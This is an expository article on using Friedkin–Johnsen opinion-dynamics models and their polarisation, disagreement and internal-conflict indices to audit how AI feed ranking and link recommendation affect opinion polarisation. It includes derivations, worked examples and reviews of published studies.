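# Auditing AI feed ranking with Friedkin–Johnsen measures of polarisation and disagreement

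## The Friedkin–Johnsen model and its polarisation and disagreement indices

To estimate whether a change in how a platform's AI ranks posts will push its users' opinions further apart, computer scientists typically use the Friedkin–Johnsen (FJ) model, a model of social influence from mathematical sociology. In this model, each person repeatedly averages a fixed opinion of their own with the opinions of the people they hear from. Researchers calculate where everyone's opinion settles under the old ranking and under the new one, then compare the two outcomes using a polarisation index, which measures how far opinions lie from their average, and a disagreement index, which measures how far apart people are from their own contacts. Researchers disagree about whether these indices are good enough to base an audit on. Much of the dispute depends on details of the model, which is small enough to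 work through by hand.

A chronological feed shows a user the posts of the accounts they follow, newest first. In a ranked feed, a machine-learning model predicts how likely the user is to click on, like or reply to each available post, and the platform puts the posts with the highest predicted likelihood at the top. What a user reads can therefore change a good deal even if they follow the same accounts. For example, they may see a friend's posts every morning because they usually like them, and stop seeing a cousin's posts because they usually scroll past them.

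Chitra and Musco (2019), in *Understanding Filter Bubbles and Polarization in Social Networks*, model a feed as a set of tie weights. A tie weight is how strongly one user's opinion counts for another. Showing a user more of somebody's posts raises the weight between the two, and showing fewer lowers it. The exposure graph is the weighted network of whose posts reach whom under a given feed. Changing the ranking changes this graph but not the people or their underlying views. Chitra and Musco also hold each user's total tie weight constant, because otherwise an operator could reduce disagreement simply by having people spend less time on the network. Everything computed from the model depends on the assumption that users are influenced by the posts they see.

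### From DeGroot's averaging to Friedkin and Johnsen

Friedkin, a sociologist, traces the idea that opinions form by averaging from the psychologist John French's work in 1956, through the statistician Morris DeGroot's in 1974, to the Friedkin–Johnsen model. In DeGroot's model, each person holds a single opinion and at every step replaces it with a weighted average of their contacts' opinions. On a connected network, this process ends with everyone in agreement, except in special cases where opinions swap back and forth forever.

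That result makes it hard to use the model to study lasting division. Friedkin and Johnsen (1990), in *Social influence and opinions*, kept the averaging but tied each person to a starting opinion. Each person in their model has an innate opinion, which never changes, and an expressed opinion, which changes under other people's influence. Chitra and Musco describe the innate opinion as the view a person would hold in a social vacuum, shaped by background, religion or where they live. Because the innate opinion continues to affect the expressed one, people can talk to each other indefinitely and still differ. Control theorists sometimes call innate opinions "prejudices", as in *Opinion evolution in time-varying social influence networks with prejudiced agents* (2017), where anchoring to them may prevent consensus.

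The FJ model is one of many models of how opinions change. Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017), in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, treat it as one of four classic models from the 1950s to the 1990s. Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan (2025), in *Opinion Dynamics*, discuss it alongside several others with continuous opinions, including the Hegselmann–Krause model, in which people ignore anyone whose view is too far from their own. According to Li and Zhao (2021), in *Evaluation and Control of Opinion Polarization and Disagreement*, computer scientists studying polarisation settled on FJ because its final opinions have a closed-form solution. This makes the model convenient to use, but has no bearing on whether people behave as it describes.

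*Theoretical Models for Opinion Polarization via Local Edge Dynamics* (Musco, Lechowicz and Bhalla, 2023) presents its own FJ-based model as highly stylised, meant to help explain what drives polarisation rather than to depict the real world accurately. But an auditor wants a verdict on one particular feed.

### The update rule and where it settles

At each step, user i replaces their expressed opinion zᵢ with

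zᵢ = (sᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼzⱼ) / (1 + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ)

where sᵢ is the user's innate opinion, a number from −1 to 1, and wᵢⱼ is the tie weight between users i and j. The 1 in the denominator is the weight on the user's own innate opinion, and it fixes the scale for all the others. Somebody whose tie weights add up to 2 gives their innate opinion a third of the say and their contacts the remaining two thirds.

In some papers, people differ in how much weight they put on themselves, although *Fast Evaluation for Relevant Quantities of Opinion Dynamics* (Xu, Bao and Zhang, 2021) describes a weight of 1 as the common choice. The opinion scale also varies, and in some papers it runs from 0 to 1. Stretching that scale to −1 to 1 doubles every distance between opinions and quadruples every squared distance, so comparisons of figures across studies need to account for the scale.

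To find where the process stops, suppose that it has stopped, so that the same z stands on both sides of the rule. Write dᵢ for user i's total tie weight and multiply through by the denominator:

zᵢ + (dᵢzᵢ − Σⱼ wᵢⱼzⱼ) = sᵢ

The bracket is one row of a matrix product. The Laplacian, L, is the matrix with each user's total tie weight on the diagonal and minus the individual tie weights everywhere else, so the bracket is the i-th entry of Lz. Stacking the equations for all users gives (I + L)z = s, where I is the identity matrix, and therefore

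z = (I + L)⁻¹s

This is the equilibrium. The inverse always exists, so each network and set of innate opinions has exactly one equilibrium, which does not depend on the opinions people first express.

Each entry of the inverse matrix is the share that one person's innate opinion has in another person's expressed opinion. Xu and colleagues work out a case with five people in a row, each tied with weight 1 to the people next to them. For the person at the end of the row, the shares are 34/55 for their own innate opinion, 13/55 for their neighbour's, and 5/55, 2/55 and 1/55 for those of the people further along, so everyone has some influence on them, but it falls quickly with distance.

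*Measuring and moderating opinion polarization in social networks* (Matakos, Terzi and Tsaparas, 2017) uses a random walk that gives the same shares. The walk starts at a user and, at each step, either stops or moves to one of the current user's contacts. The probability of stopping is proportional to the weight on that user's innate opinion, and the probability of moving to a contact is proportional to the weight of the tie. The starting user's expressed opinion is the average innate opinion of the users where such walks stop. If a feed surrounds a user with like-minded people, the walks seldom leave that group, and the user's expressed opinion stays extreme.

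### Polarisation, disagreement and internal conflict

Matakos and colleagues say they were the first to build a polarisation measure on the FJ model. Their index is the sum of the squared expressed opinions divided by the number of users. They test it on networks of 20 users, ten with innate opinion −1 and ten with +1. With ties placed at random, the index is 0.03. With two dense groups that have few ties between them and each hold one opinion, it is 0.30. When the groups stay the same but the opinions are assigned at random, it falls back to 0.03. Splitting a network into dense groups therefore does not raise the index unless the groups line up with opinion.

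Their index measures distance from neutrality, so a population that unanimously held the opinion +1 would get the highest possible score. In *Minimizing Polarization and Disagreement in Social Networks*, Musco, Musco and Tsourakakis (2017) avoid this by defining their polarisation index, P, as the sum of squared distances of expressed opinions from their mean. A unanimous population then scores zero, whatever its opinion. Most later papers use this version. P is a sum, so it grows with the number of users unless it is divided by that number, although several of these papers call it the variance. Xu and colleagues keep the uncentred sum of squares as a separate measure called controversy, which equals P when the mean opinion is zero.

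The disagreement index, D, comes from the same paper by Musco and colleagues. It is the sum, over all ties, of the squared difference between the two expressed opinions multiplied by the tie weight. Researchers had previously measured squared differences across ties under the name "tension", and Matakos and colleagues had already noted that this measure works less well when like-minded people talk only to each other, because there is then little disagreement across ties to record. Tie weights affect D both directly, as multipliers, and indirectly, through the expressed opinions, so a change of feed can raise or lower it.

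Musco and colleagues illustrate the tension between P and D with three people whose innate opinions, on the 0-to-1 scale, are 0, 0 and 1. A recommender may create one link of weight 1. If it links the two who agree, P stays at 0.667 and D stays at 0. If it links one of them with the third person, the linked pair's opinions move to 1/3 and 2/3, P falls to 0.222 and D rises to 0.111, which halves the sum of the two indices.

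That sum, P + D, is the disagreement–polarisation index. It is popular largely because it is a convex function of the tie weights, as Musco and colleagues prove, so a computer can reliably find the network with the lowest value for a given total weight. Li and Zhao note that convexity fails when polarisation and disagreement are weighted unequally. But an audit compares existing feeds and does not have to search for the best one, so an auditor who cares more about one measure than the other has no particular reason to keep the equal weighting.

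The third measure, internal conflict, is the sum of squared differences between people's expressed and innate opinions. Xu and colleagues credit it to Chen, Lijffijt and De Bie's *Quantifying and minimizing risk of conflict in social networks* (2018), which calls D external conflict. Chen, Lijffijt and De Bie studied a slightly different question from the other two teams, namely how much conflict a network could produce, on average or at worst, over all possible sets of innate opinions.

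Each of these quantities has a formula that uses only the innate opinions and the network. In the table, s̄ and z̄ are the innate and expressed opinions with their means subtracted. The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row, so z̄ᵀz̄ is the sum of the squared entries of z̄.

| Quantity | From expressed opinions | From innate opinions and the network |
|---|---|---|
| Polarisation index, P | z̄ᵀz̄ | s̄ᵀ(I + L)⁻²s̄ |
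| Disagreement index, D | z̄ᵀLz̄ | s̄ᵀ(I + L)⁻¹L(I + L)⁻¹s̄ |
| Disagreement–polarisation index, P + D | z̄ᵀ(I + L)z̄ | s̄ᵀ(I + L)⁻¹s̄ |
| Internal conflict | z̄ᵀL²z̄ | s̄ᵀ(I + L)⁻¹L²(I + L)⁻¹s̄ |

The right-hand column makes the indices attractive for audits because an auditor can compute them from s and L, without simulating a conversation or waiting for opinions to change. However, auditors can't observe innate opinions directly, so they have to estimate them. The definitions have been stable for years. *Efficient Algorithms for Relevant Quantities of Friedkin-Johnsen Opinion Dynamics Model* (2025) and *Fast Computation and Optimization for Opinion-Based Quantities of Friedkin-Johnsen Model* (2026) still use P, D and internal conflict in the same form, for networks whose ties all have weight 1.

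### An identity that limits what a feed can do

The three measures are not independent. For any network with symmetric ties, meaning that each tie carries the same weight in both directions,

P + 2D + internal conflict = s̄ᵀs̄

The right-hand side is the sum of squared mean-centred innate opinions, or the innate spread for short. Chitra and Musco call this a conservation law and credit it to earlier work.

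The proof takes a few lines. Start with the mean. The equilibrium condition is (I + L)z = s; add it up over all users. Every column of a symmetric Laplacian sums to zero, because a user's total tie weight on the diagonal cancels against the individual weights below and above it. The Laplacian therefore drops out, and the expressed opinions have the same total as the innate ones. Since the two means are equal, and since L turns any constant into zero, the equilibrium condition also holds for the centred opinions: s̄ = (I + L)z̄. Now square both sides:

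s̄ᵀs̄ = z̄ᵀ(I + L)²z̄ = z̄ᵀz̄ + 2z̄ᵀLz̄ + z̄ᵀL²z̄

The first term on the right is P, the second is 2D, and the third is internal conflict, the sum of squared gaps between innate and expressed opinions. The equilibrium condition gives these gaps as s̄ − z̄ = Lz̄, so their sum of squares is z̄ᵀL²z̄.

In this version of the model, re-ranking posts cannot move the population's mean opinion to the left or the right, however lopsided the ranking. An auditor therefore cannot use the mean to detect a feed that favours one party.

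The other consequence is that polarisation, P, can never exceed the innate spread, because D and internal conflict are sums of squares with non-negative weights and so cannot be negative. The symmetric FJ model therefore cannot show a feed driving the population as a whole to more extreme views than users would have reached alone. In this model, saying that an algorithm "amplifies" polarisation can only mean that it produces more polarisation than another feed would.

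Both results depend on influence being symmetric, and they can fail where it runs one way, as when a user follows an account that does not follow back. They also depend on everyone putting the same weight on their innate opinion. *Effects of Stubbornness on Opinion Dynamics* (2022) extends the conservation law to people who differ in stubbornness, but it uses a mean and squared gaps that give stubborn people more weight. When stubbornness differs, the unweighted average can change, and unweighted P no longer has the same upper bound.

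The factor of 2 in front of D can be understood by adding up stress across users. We can define a user's stress as the squared gap between their expressed and innate opinions plus the weighted squared gaps between their expressed opinion and those of their contacts. The FJ update rule picks the opinion that minimises a user's stress while everyone else's opinions stay fixed. Summing stress over all users counts each tie twice, once from each end, so total stress is 2D plus internal conflict. (Xu and colleagues give the total as D plus internal conflict, which counts each tie only once.) By the identity, polarisation plus total stress equals the innate spread. With innate opinions fixed, any feed that lowers its users' total stress at equilibrium therefore raises polarisation by the same amount.

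### A network of four users

Ann and Ben have innate opinion +1, and Carl and Dora have innate opinion −1. Ann and Dora are each tied to Ben and Carl, so every user has one ally and one opponent among their contacts. All ties are symmetric, and each user's tie weights sum to 2. The average innate opinion is zero and the innate spread is 4.

Under a mixed feed, each user gives weight 1 to their ally and weight 1 to their opponent. Ann's row of the Laplacian is then 2, −1, −1, 0, with the users in the order Ann, Ben, Carl, Dora. By symmetry Ann and Ben end up with the same expressed opinion, x, and Carl and Dora with −x. Ann's update rule becomes

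x = (1 + x − x) / 3 = 1/3

The opinions of her ally and her opponent cancel out, so her expressed opinion is a third of her innate one. All four users are 1/3 from the mean, so P = 4 × (1/3)² = 0.444. The two ties between allies contribute nothing to D. The two ties between opponents each have weight 1 and span a gap of 2/3, so D = 2 × (2/3)² = 0.889.

Now the platform introduces a sorted feed, in which posts from allies crowd out most posts from opponents. The ally's weight rises to 1.9 and the opponent's falls to 0.1. The total is still 2. Ann's rule is now

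x = (1 + 1.9x − 0.1x) / 3

which gives 3x = 1 + 1.8x, and so x = 5/6. Starting from her innate opinion of 1, Ann moves to 0.933, then 0.893, then 0.869, closing two fifths of the remaining distance to 0.833 at each step. P is 4 × (5/6)² = 2.778. The gap between opponents has widened to 5/3, but each tie across it has a weight of only 0.1, so D = 2 × 0.1 × (5/3)² = 0.556.

| | Mixed feed | Sorted feed |
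|---|---|---|
| Weight on ally, weight on opponent | 1, 1 | 1.9, 0.1 |
| Expressed opinions | ±1/3 | ±5/6 |
| Polarisation index, P | 0.444 | 2.778 |
| Disagreement index, D | 0.889 | 0.556 |
| P + D | 1.333 | 3.333 |
| Internal conflict | 1.778 | 0.111 |
| P + 2D + internal conflict | 4 | 4 |

Under the sorted feed, disagreement falls by 37.5% while polarisation rises 6.25-fold. An auditor who tracked only D would record this as an improvement. Users might agree, because their total stress drops from 3.556 to 1.222. This drop of 2.333 equals the rise in P. A random walk that starts at Ann ends with an opponent's innate opinion one time in three under the mixed feed and one time in twelve under the sorted one.

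Nobody in this example becomes more extreme than they were at the start. Ann's innate opinion is 1, and both feeds pull her towards the middle, but the sorted feed pulls her much less. The 6.25-fold rise therefore reflects less moderation under the sorted feed than under the mixed one.

The figures also depend on how strong the sorting is. If b is the weight on the opponent, the expressed opinions are ±1/(1 + 2b), which gives P = 4/(1 + 2b)² and D = 8b/(1 + 2b)². The ally's weight does not appear because allies already agree, so averaging their opinions changes nothing. As b shrinks from 1 towards 0, P rises throughout. D rises to a peak of 1 at b = 0.5, then falls, dropping below its starting value of 0.889 once b is under 0.25. Relative to their starting values, mild sorting therefore raises both indices, while heavy sorting raises P and lowers D.

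### Choosing a baseline feed

P is meaningful only by comparison, so an auditor has to specify a baseline feed to compare the audited feed with, keeping the same users and innate opinions under both. In the example, the mixed feed was the baseline.

Comparing a feed with no feed at all is close to worthless as a test, because with symmetric ties a feed can never produce more polarisation than no contact. When every tie weight is zero, the four users express their innate opinions, so P is 4. Against that baseline, the sorted feed cuts polarisation by about 31% and the mixed feed by 89%.

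A chronological feed is a more useful and obvious baseline because it doesn't require predicting what each user will like. However, its mixture of opinions is not neutral, because it depends on whom people chose to follow and gives the most room to whoever posts most often. A platform deciding whether to launch a new ranking algorithm might prefer to use its current algorithm as the baseline, which would measure only the effect of switching between the two.

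The choice of baseline can reverse a verdict on polarisation. Suppose a third feed for the same four users puts weight 1.5 on the ally and 0.5 on the opponent. Its polarisation, P, is 1, which is more than double the mixed feed's and 64% below the sorted feed's. Its disagreement, D, is also 1, higher than under either of the others. A regulator comparing this feed with the mixed one could report that polarisation rose, while a company replacing the sorted one could use the same values of P and D to report that it fell.

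The total weight users give to what they read also affects P, even if its division between ally and opponent stays the same. Suppose users of the sorted feed double the weight they give to everything they read there, so that the ally gets 3.8 and the opponent 0.2. P falls from 2.778 to 2.041, because everyone's innate opinion now counts for relatively less. In the model, then, reading more of an equally one-sided feed lowers polarisation. Holding total tie weight fixed, as Chitra and Musco do, keeps this effect out of the comparison between two feeds, but the auditor still has to decide what the total should be. The auditor can use a platform's logs to count how often Ben's posts reached Ann, but not to measure how much those posts weigh against her innate opinion.

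## The case for the indices: a feed that avoids disagreement can raise polarisation

Researchers who apply the FJ indices to recommendation have to assume tie weights that they can't measure directly, but they can then connect a ranking choice, which a platform makes separately for each user, to an outcome for the whole population. Someone who reads one user's feed can count the posts from opponents, but can't see how the feeds of that user's contacts affect what those contacts post. In Xu and colleagues' example of five people in a row, 8/55 of the end person's opinion comes from people whose posts that person never sees.

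An audit's result also depends on when the feeds are checked. If the platform in the four-user example halves the weight on links between opponents and moves the rest to links between allies, D drops at once from 0.889 to 0.444, then climbs to 1 as the two sides hear less from each other and drift apart. An auditor who checked the feeds on the first day would have reported less disagreement.

### The network administrator

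Chitra and Musco asked whether the FJ model supports the "filter bubble" theory of the activist Eli Pariser, who argued that platforms keep people engaged by showing them views they already hold, and that this divides society. Chitra and Musco represent the platform as a "network administrator" who changes tie weights to minimise the disagreement index, D, on the assumption that users engage more with posts they agree with. The administrator does not take polarisation into account.

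In each round of the model, users' opinions first settle at the equilibrium for the current network. The administrator then takes those opinions as given and picks the tie weights that minimise disagreement. These two steps repeat on the new network until nothing changes.

As well as holding each user's total tie weight constant, Chitra and Musco limit how far the weights can move from the original network:

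‖W − W⁽⁰⁾‖ ≤ ε‖W⁽⁰⁾‖

W holds the new tie weights, W⁽⁰⁾ holds the original ones, and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. A larger ε gives the administrator more freedom. Because the formula squares each change, a few large changes count more than many small ones. If all ties start with weight 1, ε = 0.4 allows the administrator to raise half of them by 40% and lower the other half by 40%, or to replace 8% of them.

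There is a good reason to expect polarisation to rise. On any given network, the equilibrium opinions are the ones that minimise D plus internal conflict. The administrator's move lowers D without touching internal conflict, because it changes no opinions. Each step therefore reduces D plus internal conflict, or at worst leaves it unchanged. Chitra and Musco use this to show that the process converges, and argue informally that polarisation should grow. Their conservation law makes the argument exact. Since P + 2D + internal conflict equals the innate spread,

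P + D = innate spread − (D + internal conflict)

so P + D can never fall from one equilibrium to the next. If the administrator ends up with less disagreement than at the start, P must have risen by at least as much as D fell.

### Results on Reddit and Twitter

The algebra gives the direction of the change but not its size, so Chitra and Musco ran the model on two real networks. The Twitter network has 548 users and 3,638 ties, and covers a debate about the 2013 Delhi assembly elections. The Reddit network has 556 people who posted in the site's politics forum, and 8,969 ties between those who also had other forums in common.

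Chitra and Musco averaged the sentiment scores that software had given to each user's posts and treated the average as the user's expressed opinion. They then ran the model backwards, with s = (I + L)z, to get innate opinions. They set values below −1 to −1 and values above 1 to 1. They describe the result as a rough estimate.

Running the model backwards to infer innate opinions from expressed ones magnifies small differences. The average Reddit user in this network has 32 ties. If each tie has weight 1 and a user's posts score 0.05 above the average for their contacts, the formula puts the user's innate opinion 1.6 above their expressed one. The result is usually above the top of the scale and is set to 1, so a slight difference in tone can be recorded as an extreme political view.

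In their June 2019 preprint, Chitra and Musco report that polarisation rises more than 40-fold when the administrator changes 40% of the tie weight. At ε = 0.5, it rises about 700-fold on the Reddit network and about 60-fold on the Twitter network. In an illustrative synthetic network, changing 20% of the tie weight raises polarisation by 180%, and changing 30% raises it by 260%. Their August 2019 workshop paper repeats the 40-fold, 180% and 260% figures.

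The administrator doesn't always succeed in lowering disagreement. In the preprint's Reddit results, disagreement (D) is higher than at the start whenever ε is below 0.7. Li and Zhao write in their review that disagreement shrinks while polarisation rises, which doesn't match this result.

The 700-fold figure depends heavily on where the model starts. P can't exceed the innate spread, so before the administrator intervened it must have been below about 1/700 of that spread. The standard deviation of expressed opinions was therefore less than 4% of that of innate opinions, since 4% is roughly the square root of 1/700. This is expected if a typical user has 32 ties of weight 1, because their innate opinion then has only a 1/33 share in each update. An auditor who reported only the multiple would omit that opinions were nearly unanimous at baseline. Reporting P as a share of the innate spread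 under each feed would avoid this.

### Fragile consensus

Chitra and Musco explain this sensitivity with a stochastic block model, a random network that here has two communities of n users each. Everyone in one community has innate opinion +1, and everyone in the other has −1. Any two users have a tie with probability p if they belong to the same community, and with a lower probability q if they don't.

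The calculation is easiest on the average network, where every possible tie exists with a weight equal to its probability. Each user's ties to the other community then have a total weight of b = nq. The formulas from the four-user example still apply, so expressed opinions are ±1/(1 + 2b) and P = 2n/(1 + 2b)². These values again depend only on ties between the communities. The table gives both indices as a share of the innate spread, 2n.

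| Weight on the other side, b | Expressed opinions | P | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±0.048 | 0.2% | 4.5% |
| 5 | ±0.091 | 0.8% | 8.3% |
| 1 | ±0.333 | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| 0.5 | ±0.500 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 0.1 | ±0.833 | 69.4% | 13.9% |

Chitra and Musco prove that actual random networks behave similarly. For large enough n, P lies within constant factors of 2n/(1 + 2nq)² with 97% probability, if users have at least one tie to the other side on average and enough ties to their own. They don't calculate the constants, so the theorem shows how P depends on ties across the divide but doesn't give P's exact value.

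They call the state in the first row of the table "fragile consensus", because the two sides nearly agree but would move apart quickly if they lost contact. Suppose each user has 90 ties to their own side and 10 to the other, all of weight 1. Removing nine of each user's ten ties to the other side would cut only 9% of all ties but raise P 49-fold. Removing 9% of all ties at random would raise P by only about 20%. This kind of consensus is therefore fairly robust to a ranking algorithm that cuts posts indiscriminately, but not to one that singles out opponents' posts.

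The table also suggests why disagreement rose on Reddit. As in the four-user example, D rises with P until b falls to 0.5, because opinions move apart faster than the ties between them weaken. An administrator who makes modest changes to a well-connected network can therefore increase disagreement, despite choosing the best available weights in every round.

### A modified objective

Chitra and Musco also propose a remedy, which adds a penalty to the administrator's objective equal to a constant, γ, times the sum of the squared tie weights. For a fixed total weight, this sum is smallest when the weight is spread evenly, so the penalty discourages the administrator from concentrating a user's attention on a few contacts. With γ = 0.2, polarisation rises by at most 4% on either network, whatever the value of ε, compared with over 4,000% without the penalty. Disagreement rises by at most 5%.

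*Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks* (2026), a survey, also describes the penalty as barely affecting disagreement. But the 5% refers to disagreement as the model measures it. It would matter to a platform only if less disagreement brought more clicks or more time on the site, which is the assumption behind the administrator's goal. Chitra and Musco don't estimate the penalty's effect on either.

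### Suggesting new contacts

Platforms also influence who hears from whom by suggesting people to follow or befriend. *Local Edge Dynamics and Opinion Polarization* (Bhalla, Lechowicz and Musco, 2021) studies a recommender whose suggestions don't depend on users' opinions. At each step of the model, users drop 10% of their ties, and are more likely to drop a tie the further apart the two expressed opinions are. The platform then adds the same number of new ties between users who share a contact. A small share of ties, typically 5%, is permanent and represents family members and colleagues.

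Bhalla and colleagues ran this model on random networks and on samples of Reddit, Twitter and Facebook, with innate opinions drawn at random. When users dropped disagreeable ties and the platform suggested friends of friends, users separated into opposing clusters and polarisation rose sharply. Polarisation stayed essentially constant when users dropped ties at random but still received friend-of-friend suggestions. It rose very slowly when users dropped disagreeable ties but the platform suggested random people. Random suggestions keep rebuilding ties between the two sides, whereas friend-of-friend suggestions draw on the contacts users have kept.

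Without permanent ties, the network breaks into separate groups, P approaches its maximum and D falls to almost zero. When 5% of ties are permanent, the network stays connected and both indices rise before levelling off. The effect is weaker in very dense networks. Among 1,000 users with more than about 32 ties each, almost everyone is a friend of a friend, so the suggestions are close to random.

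Bhalla and colleagues also derive what a single tie does to P + D. Let δ be the difference between two users' expressed opinions, and let r be a measure of their distance in the network, which is small when many short paths connect them. Then

- adding a tie of weight 1 between them lowers P + D by δ²/(1 + r)
- removing such a tie raises P + D by δ²/(1 − r).

Replacing a disagreeable tie with an agreeable one always raises P + D if the gap across the old tie is more than about 1.3 times the gap across the new one. In slides from 2023, Musco and colleagues acknowledge that this result applies to the sum, not to P alone. The result also doesn't explain why friend-of-friend suggestions polarise the network much faster than random ones.

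Wang and Kleinberg (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Relevance and Conflict in Online Social Link Recommendations*, obtain the same formula for adding a link but draw a more optimistic conclusion. They call P + D "conflict". The formula never gives an increase, so a platform that only adds links can't raise conflict, however like-minded the people it connects. For a given topic, the links that reduce conflict most join people who are close in the network but far apart in opinion. Recommenders already tend to favour people who are close in the network, so a relevant suggestion may also reduce conflict.

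To see how often this happens, Wang and Kleinberg tested 13 methods on samples of the same Reddit and Twitter data. Twelve were link recommenders, ranging from counts of common neighbours to neural networks, and the thirteenth was a solver that minimised conflict and ignored relevance. They hid 100 real ties, mixed them with between 100 and 1,000 pairs of unconnected users, and had each method divide a total weight of 100 among the candidates. Only the real ties could enter the network. They then divided the resulting drop in conflict by the largest drop possible.

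The scores varied widely. On Reddit, one neural network reached 0.95 when real and false ties were equally common, while the Jaccard index, which compares users' sets of contacts, mostly stayed below 0.2. Relevance and conflict reduction overlap only partly. Some, but not all, of the more accurate recommenders reduced conflict more, and the solver usually reduced it the most despite identifying the fewest real ties of any method.

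This experiment couldn't have found a recommender that raised conflict, because under the formula, adding weight between people who differ always lowers conflict. The design also favours accurate methods, since a method that finds more of the hidden ties adds more weight to the network.

It matters more whether a new contact's posts replace someone else's. Wang and Kleinberg add ties to the existing ones, so users' total tie weight grows. Chitra and Musco hold total tie weight constant, and Bhalla and colleagues hold the number of ties in the network constant. If users read a fixed number of posts a day, posts from a new like-minded contact replace someone else's, and P + D can rise. *Curation Algorithms and Filter Bubbles in Social Networks*, which models the content people consume rather than their opinions, also finds that the result depends on whether the network can change. Curation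 increases polarisation when connections are fixed, but its effect is less clear when it influences how many people users follow.

Even when nobody is displaced, a lower P + D doesn't guarantee a lower P. Suppose Eva (innate opinion 0.6) is tied only to Finn (−1), and Gus (−0.6) only to Hana (1). Linking Eva and Gus lowers P + D from 1.013 to 1.006 but raises P from 0.444 to 0.473. The new link pulls both Eva and Gus towards the middle, so Eva moderates Finn less and Gus moderates Hana less. An auditor mainly concerned with polarisation should therefore not rely on the sum.

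Wang and Kleinberg also point out an awkward consequence of the conservation law. If D plus internal conflict measures users' unhappiness, as earlier researchers had proposed, then unhappiness rises by exactly as much as P + D falls. Total stress similarly trades off against P.

### If the platform maximises engagement

Critics can object that real platforms rank posts by predicted engagement, and that people also engage with posts that anger them. Kitchens, a researcher quoted in a University of Virginia news article, says that inflammatory content tends to attract the most engagement on Facebook because it provokes emotion. If many of the most provocative posts come from political opponents, an engagement-based feed might show users more of the other side than a chronological one would. In the two-community model, that would raise b and lower P, the opposite of Chitra and Musco's result.

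However, inflammatory posts about the other side often come from people on one's own side. In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025), D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues tested what happens when a ranking rewards engagement but is not instructed to reduce disagreement. They showed 1,534 Americans lists of ten news articles labelled by political leaning. Participants picked one to read and said whether they would like or share it, and their choices determined the order that later participants saw.

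One version of the ranking counted only clicks and was the same for everyone. The other gave an article 101 times as much weight when somebody liked or shared it as when they only clicked on it, and kept separate rankings for left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning participants. Under the second version, clicks on extreme articles from participants' own side rose by about 20%, mostly replacing clicks on centrist ones. For right-leaning participants, strongly right-wing articles moved up from an average position of 7.7 to 3.2, while strongly left-wing articles moved down from 6.0 to 7.7.

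So a ranking that rewards engagement can produce much the same feed as one that avoids disagreement. But this is partly due to the design, because the experimenters chose to use separate rankings for left and right. Participants also couldn't post angry replies, the kind of engagement that would push opponents' posts up. D'Ignazi and colleagues measured what people clicked on, not whether their opinions changed.

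The large increases in polarisation that Chitra and Musco found depend on the administrator's goal. If the administrator rewarded hostile exchanges between opponents, the same model could give a large decrease. *Towards Consensus* (2022) uses the indices to study how to reduce polarisation, and reports that connecting people who disagree is an effective way to do so.

Tie weights affect the indices in the same way regardless of why the weights change. The fragile consensus theorem does not assume an administrator, so it applies whether ties between communities disappear because of a ranking algorithm, a boycott or chance. In Bhalla and colleagues' model, polarisation rises even though the recommender has no access to anyone's opinions.

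The argument from the conservation law is equally general, since it holds whatever the platform was trying to maximise. An auditor can take the opinions that users express under the baseline feed and recalculate D with the audited feed's tie weights. If the result is lower than the baseline's D, P + D will be higher under the audited feed once opinions have settled. If it is higher, P + D could rise or fall, and the auditor has to compute the new equilibrium. In both cases the auditor needs to know how the feed distributes users' attention, which on a platform such as X requires data on what its ranking promotes.

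The objection does reveal a limitation of the model. The model gives an opponent's insult the same tie weight as a courteous argument from the same person, and both pull the reader's opinion towards the opponent's. A feed that filled with abuse from the other side would therefore count as reducing polarisation.

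## Computing the indices from timeline data

To audit a feed with the FJ model, an auditor has to turn records of what the feed showed its users into tie weights. Counting how often each user saw each other user's posts would be the most direct way, but a platform with a million users has about 500 billion pairs of users. Zhou, Garimella and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling the Impact of Timeline Algorithms on Opinion Dynamics Using Low-rank Updates*, use a much smaller summary that sorts posts by topic. They add it to the follower network and compute the indices for the combined network. Their method covers most of what an audit needs, but it has a serious flaw for auditing, because no feed can score worse on P + D than having no feed.

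### From topics to tie weights

The summary consists of two matrices. X has a row for each user and a column for each topic, and each entry is the share of that user's timeline that is on that topic. Y has a row for each topic and a column for each user, and each entry is the share of the posts the algorithm shows on that topic that come from that user. Every row of both matrices adds up to 1.

The product XY gives the share of each user's timeline that each other user wrote. For example, if 30% of Ann's timeline is about taxes and Carl wrote 10% of the tax posts that the algorithm shows, Carl's tax posts make up 3% of Ann's timeline. Adding up these percentages over all topics gives Carl's total share of her timeline.

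This shortcut assumes that everyone who reads about a topic sees the same mix of authors. If a feed shows left-wing posts about taxes to left-wing users and right-wing ones to right-wing users, XY will assign both groups the same balanced mix. An auditor can avoid this by treating left-wing and right-wing tax posts as separate topics, but has to know in advance which topics to split.

Influence in XY runs only from writer to reader. To make the ties symmetric, Zhou and colleagues add the transpose, YᵀXᵀ, which holds the same shares with readers and writers swapped. They justify this by saying that users want to write posts their audience will like. The ties that the feed adds to the follow graph are then

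(CW / 2n)(XY + YᵀXᵀ)

where n is the number of users, W is the total weight of the follow ties, and C sets how much influence the feed adds. The Laplacian of these ties goes on top of the follow graph's Laplacian, and the auditor computes the equilibrium as before. Because of the transpose, the users who gain the most tie weight are those whose posts reach the most people. The model treats them as strongly influenced by their audience, which seems doubtful for a newspaper or a celebrity.

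Zhou and colleagues suggest that a C of 10% or 50% may be realistic, but they don't estimate it from data. They describe C as the proportion by which the feed increases total tie weight, but the formula as written produces only half that increase (5% for a C of 10%), because W counts each follow tie once while the matrix of added ties lists each added tie twice.

### Opinions and topics for 27,000 X users

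To test the model, Zhou and colleagues collected two datasets from X. They randomly sampled accounts from an older list of those that had taken part in US political discussions. In March 2022, they began downloading the followers and up to 3,200 recent posts of each sampled account that was still active and public. The larger network has 27,058 users and 268,860 ties, and the smaller one has 1,011 users and 1,960 ties. By their count, the largest earlier public dataset with opinions had fewer than 550 users.

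The "ground-truth" opinions in these datasets are estimates from a method by the political scientist Pablo Barberá, which scores users by which known political accounts they follow. The users weren't asked what they thought. The scores were then centred on zero and rescaled to run from −1 to 1. The model uses them as innate opinions, so any errors in them carry over into the indices. Most of the scores lie towards one of the two extremes, probably because the sample consists of politically active accounts. Typical X users may be less divided.

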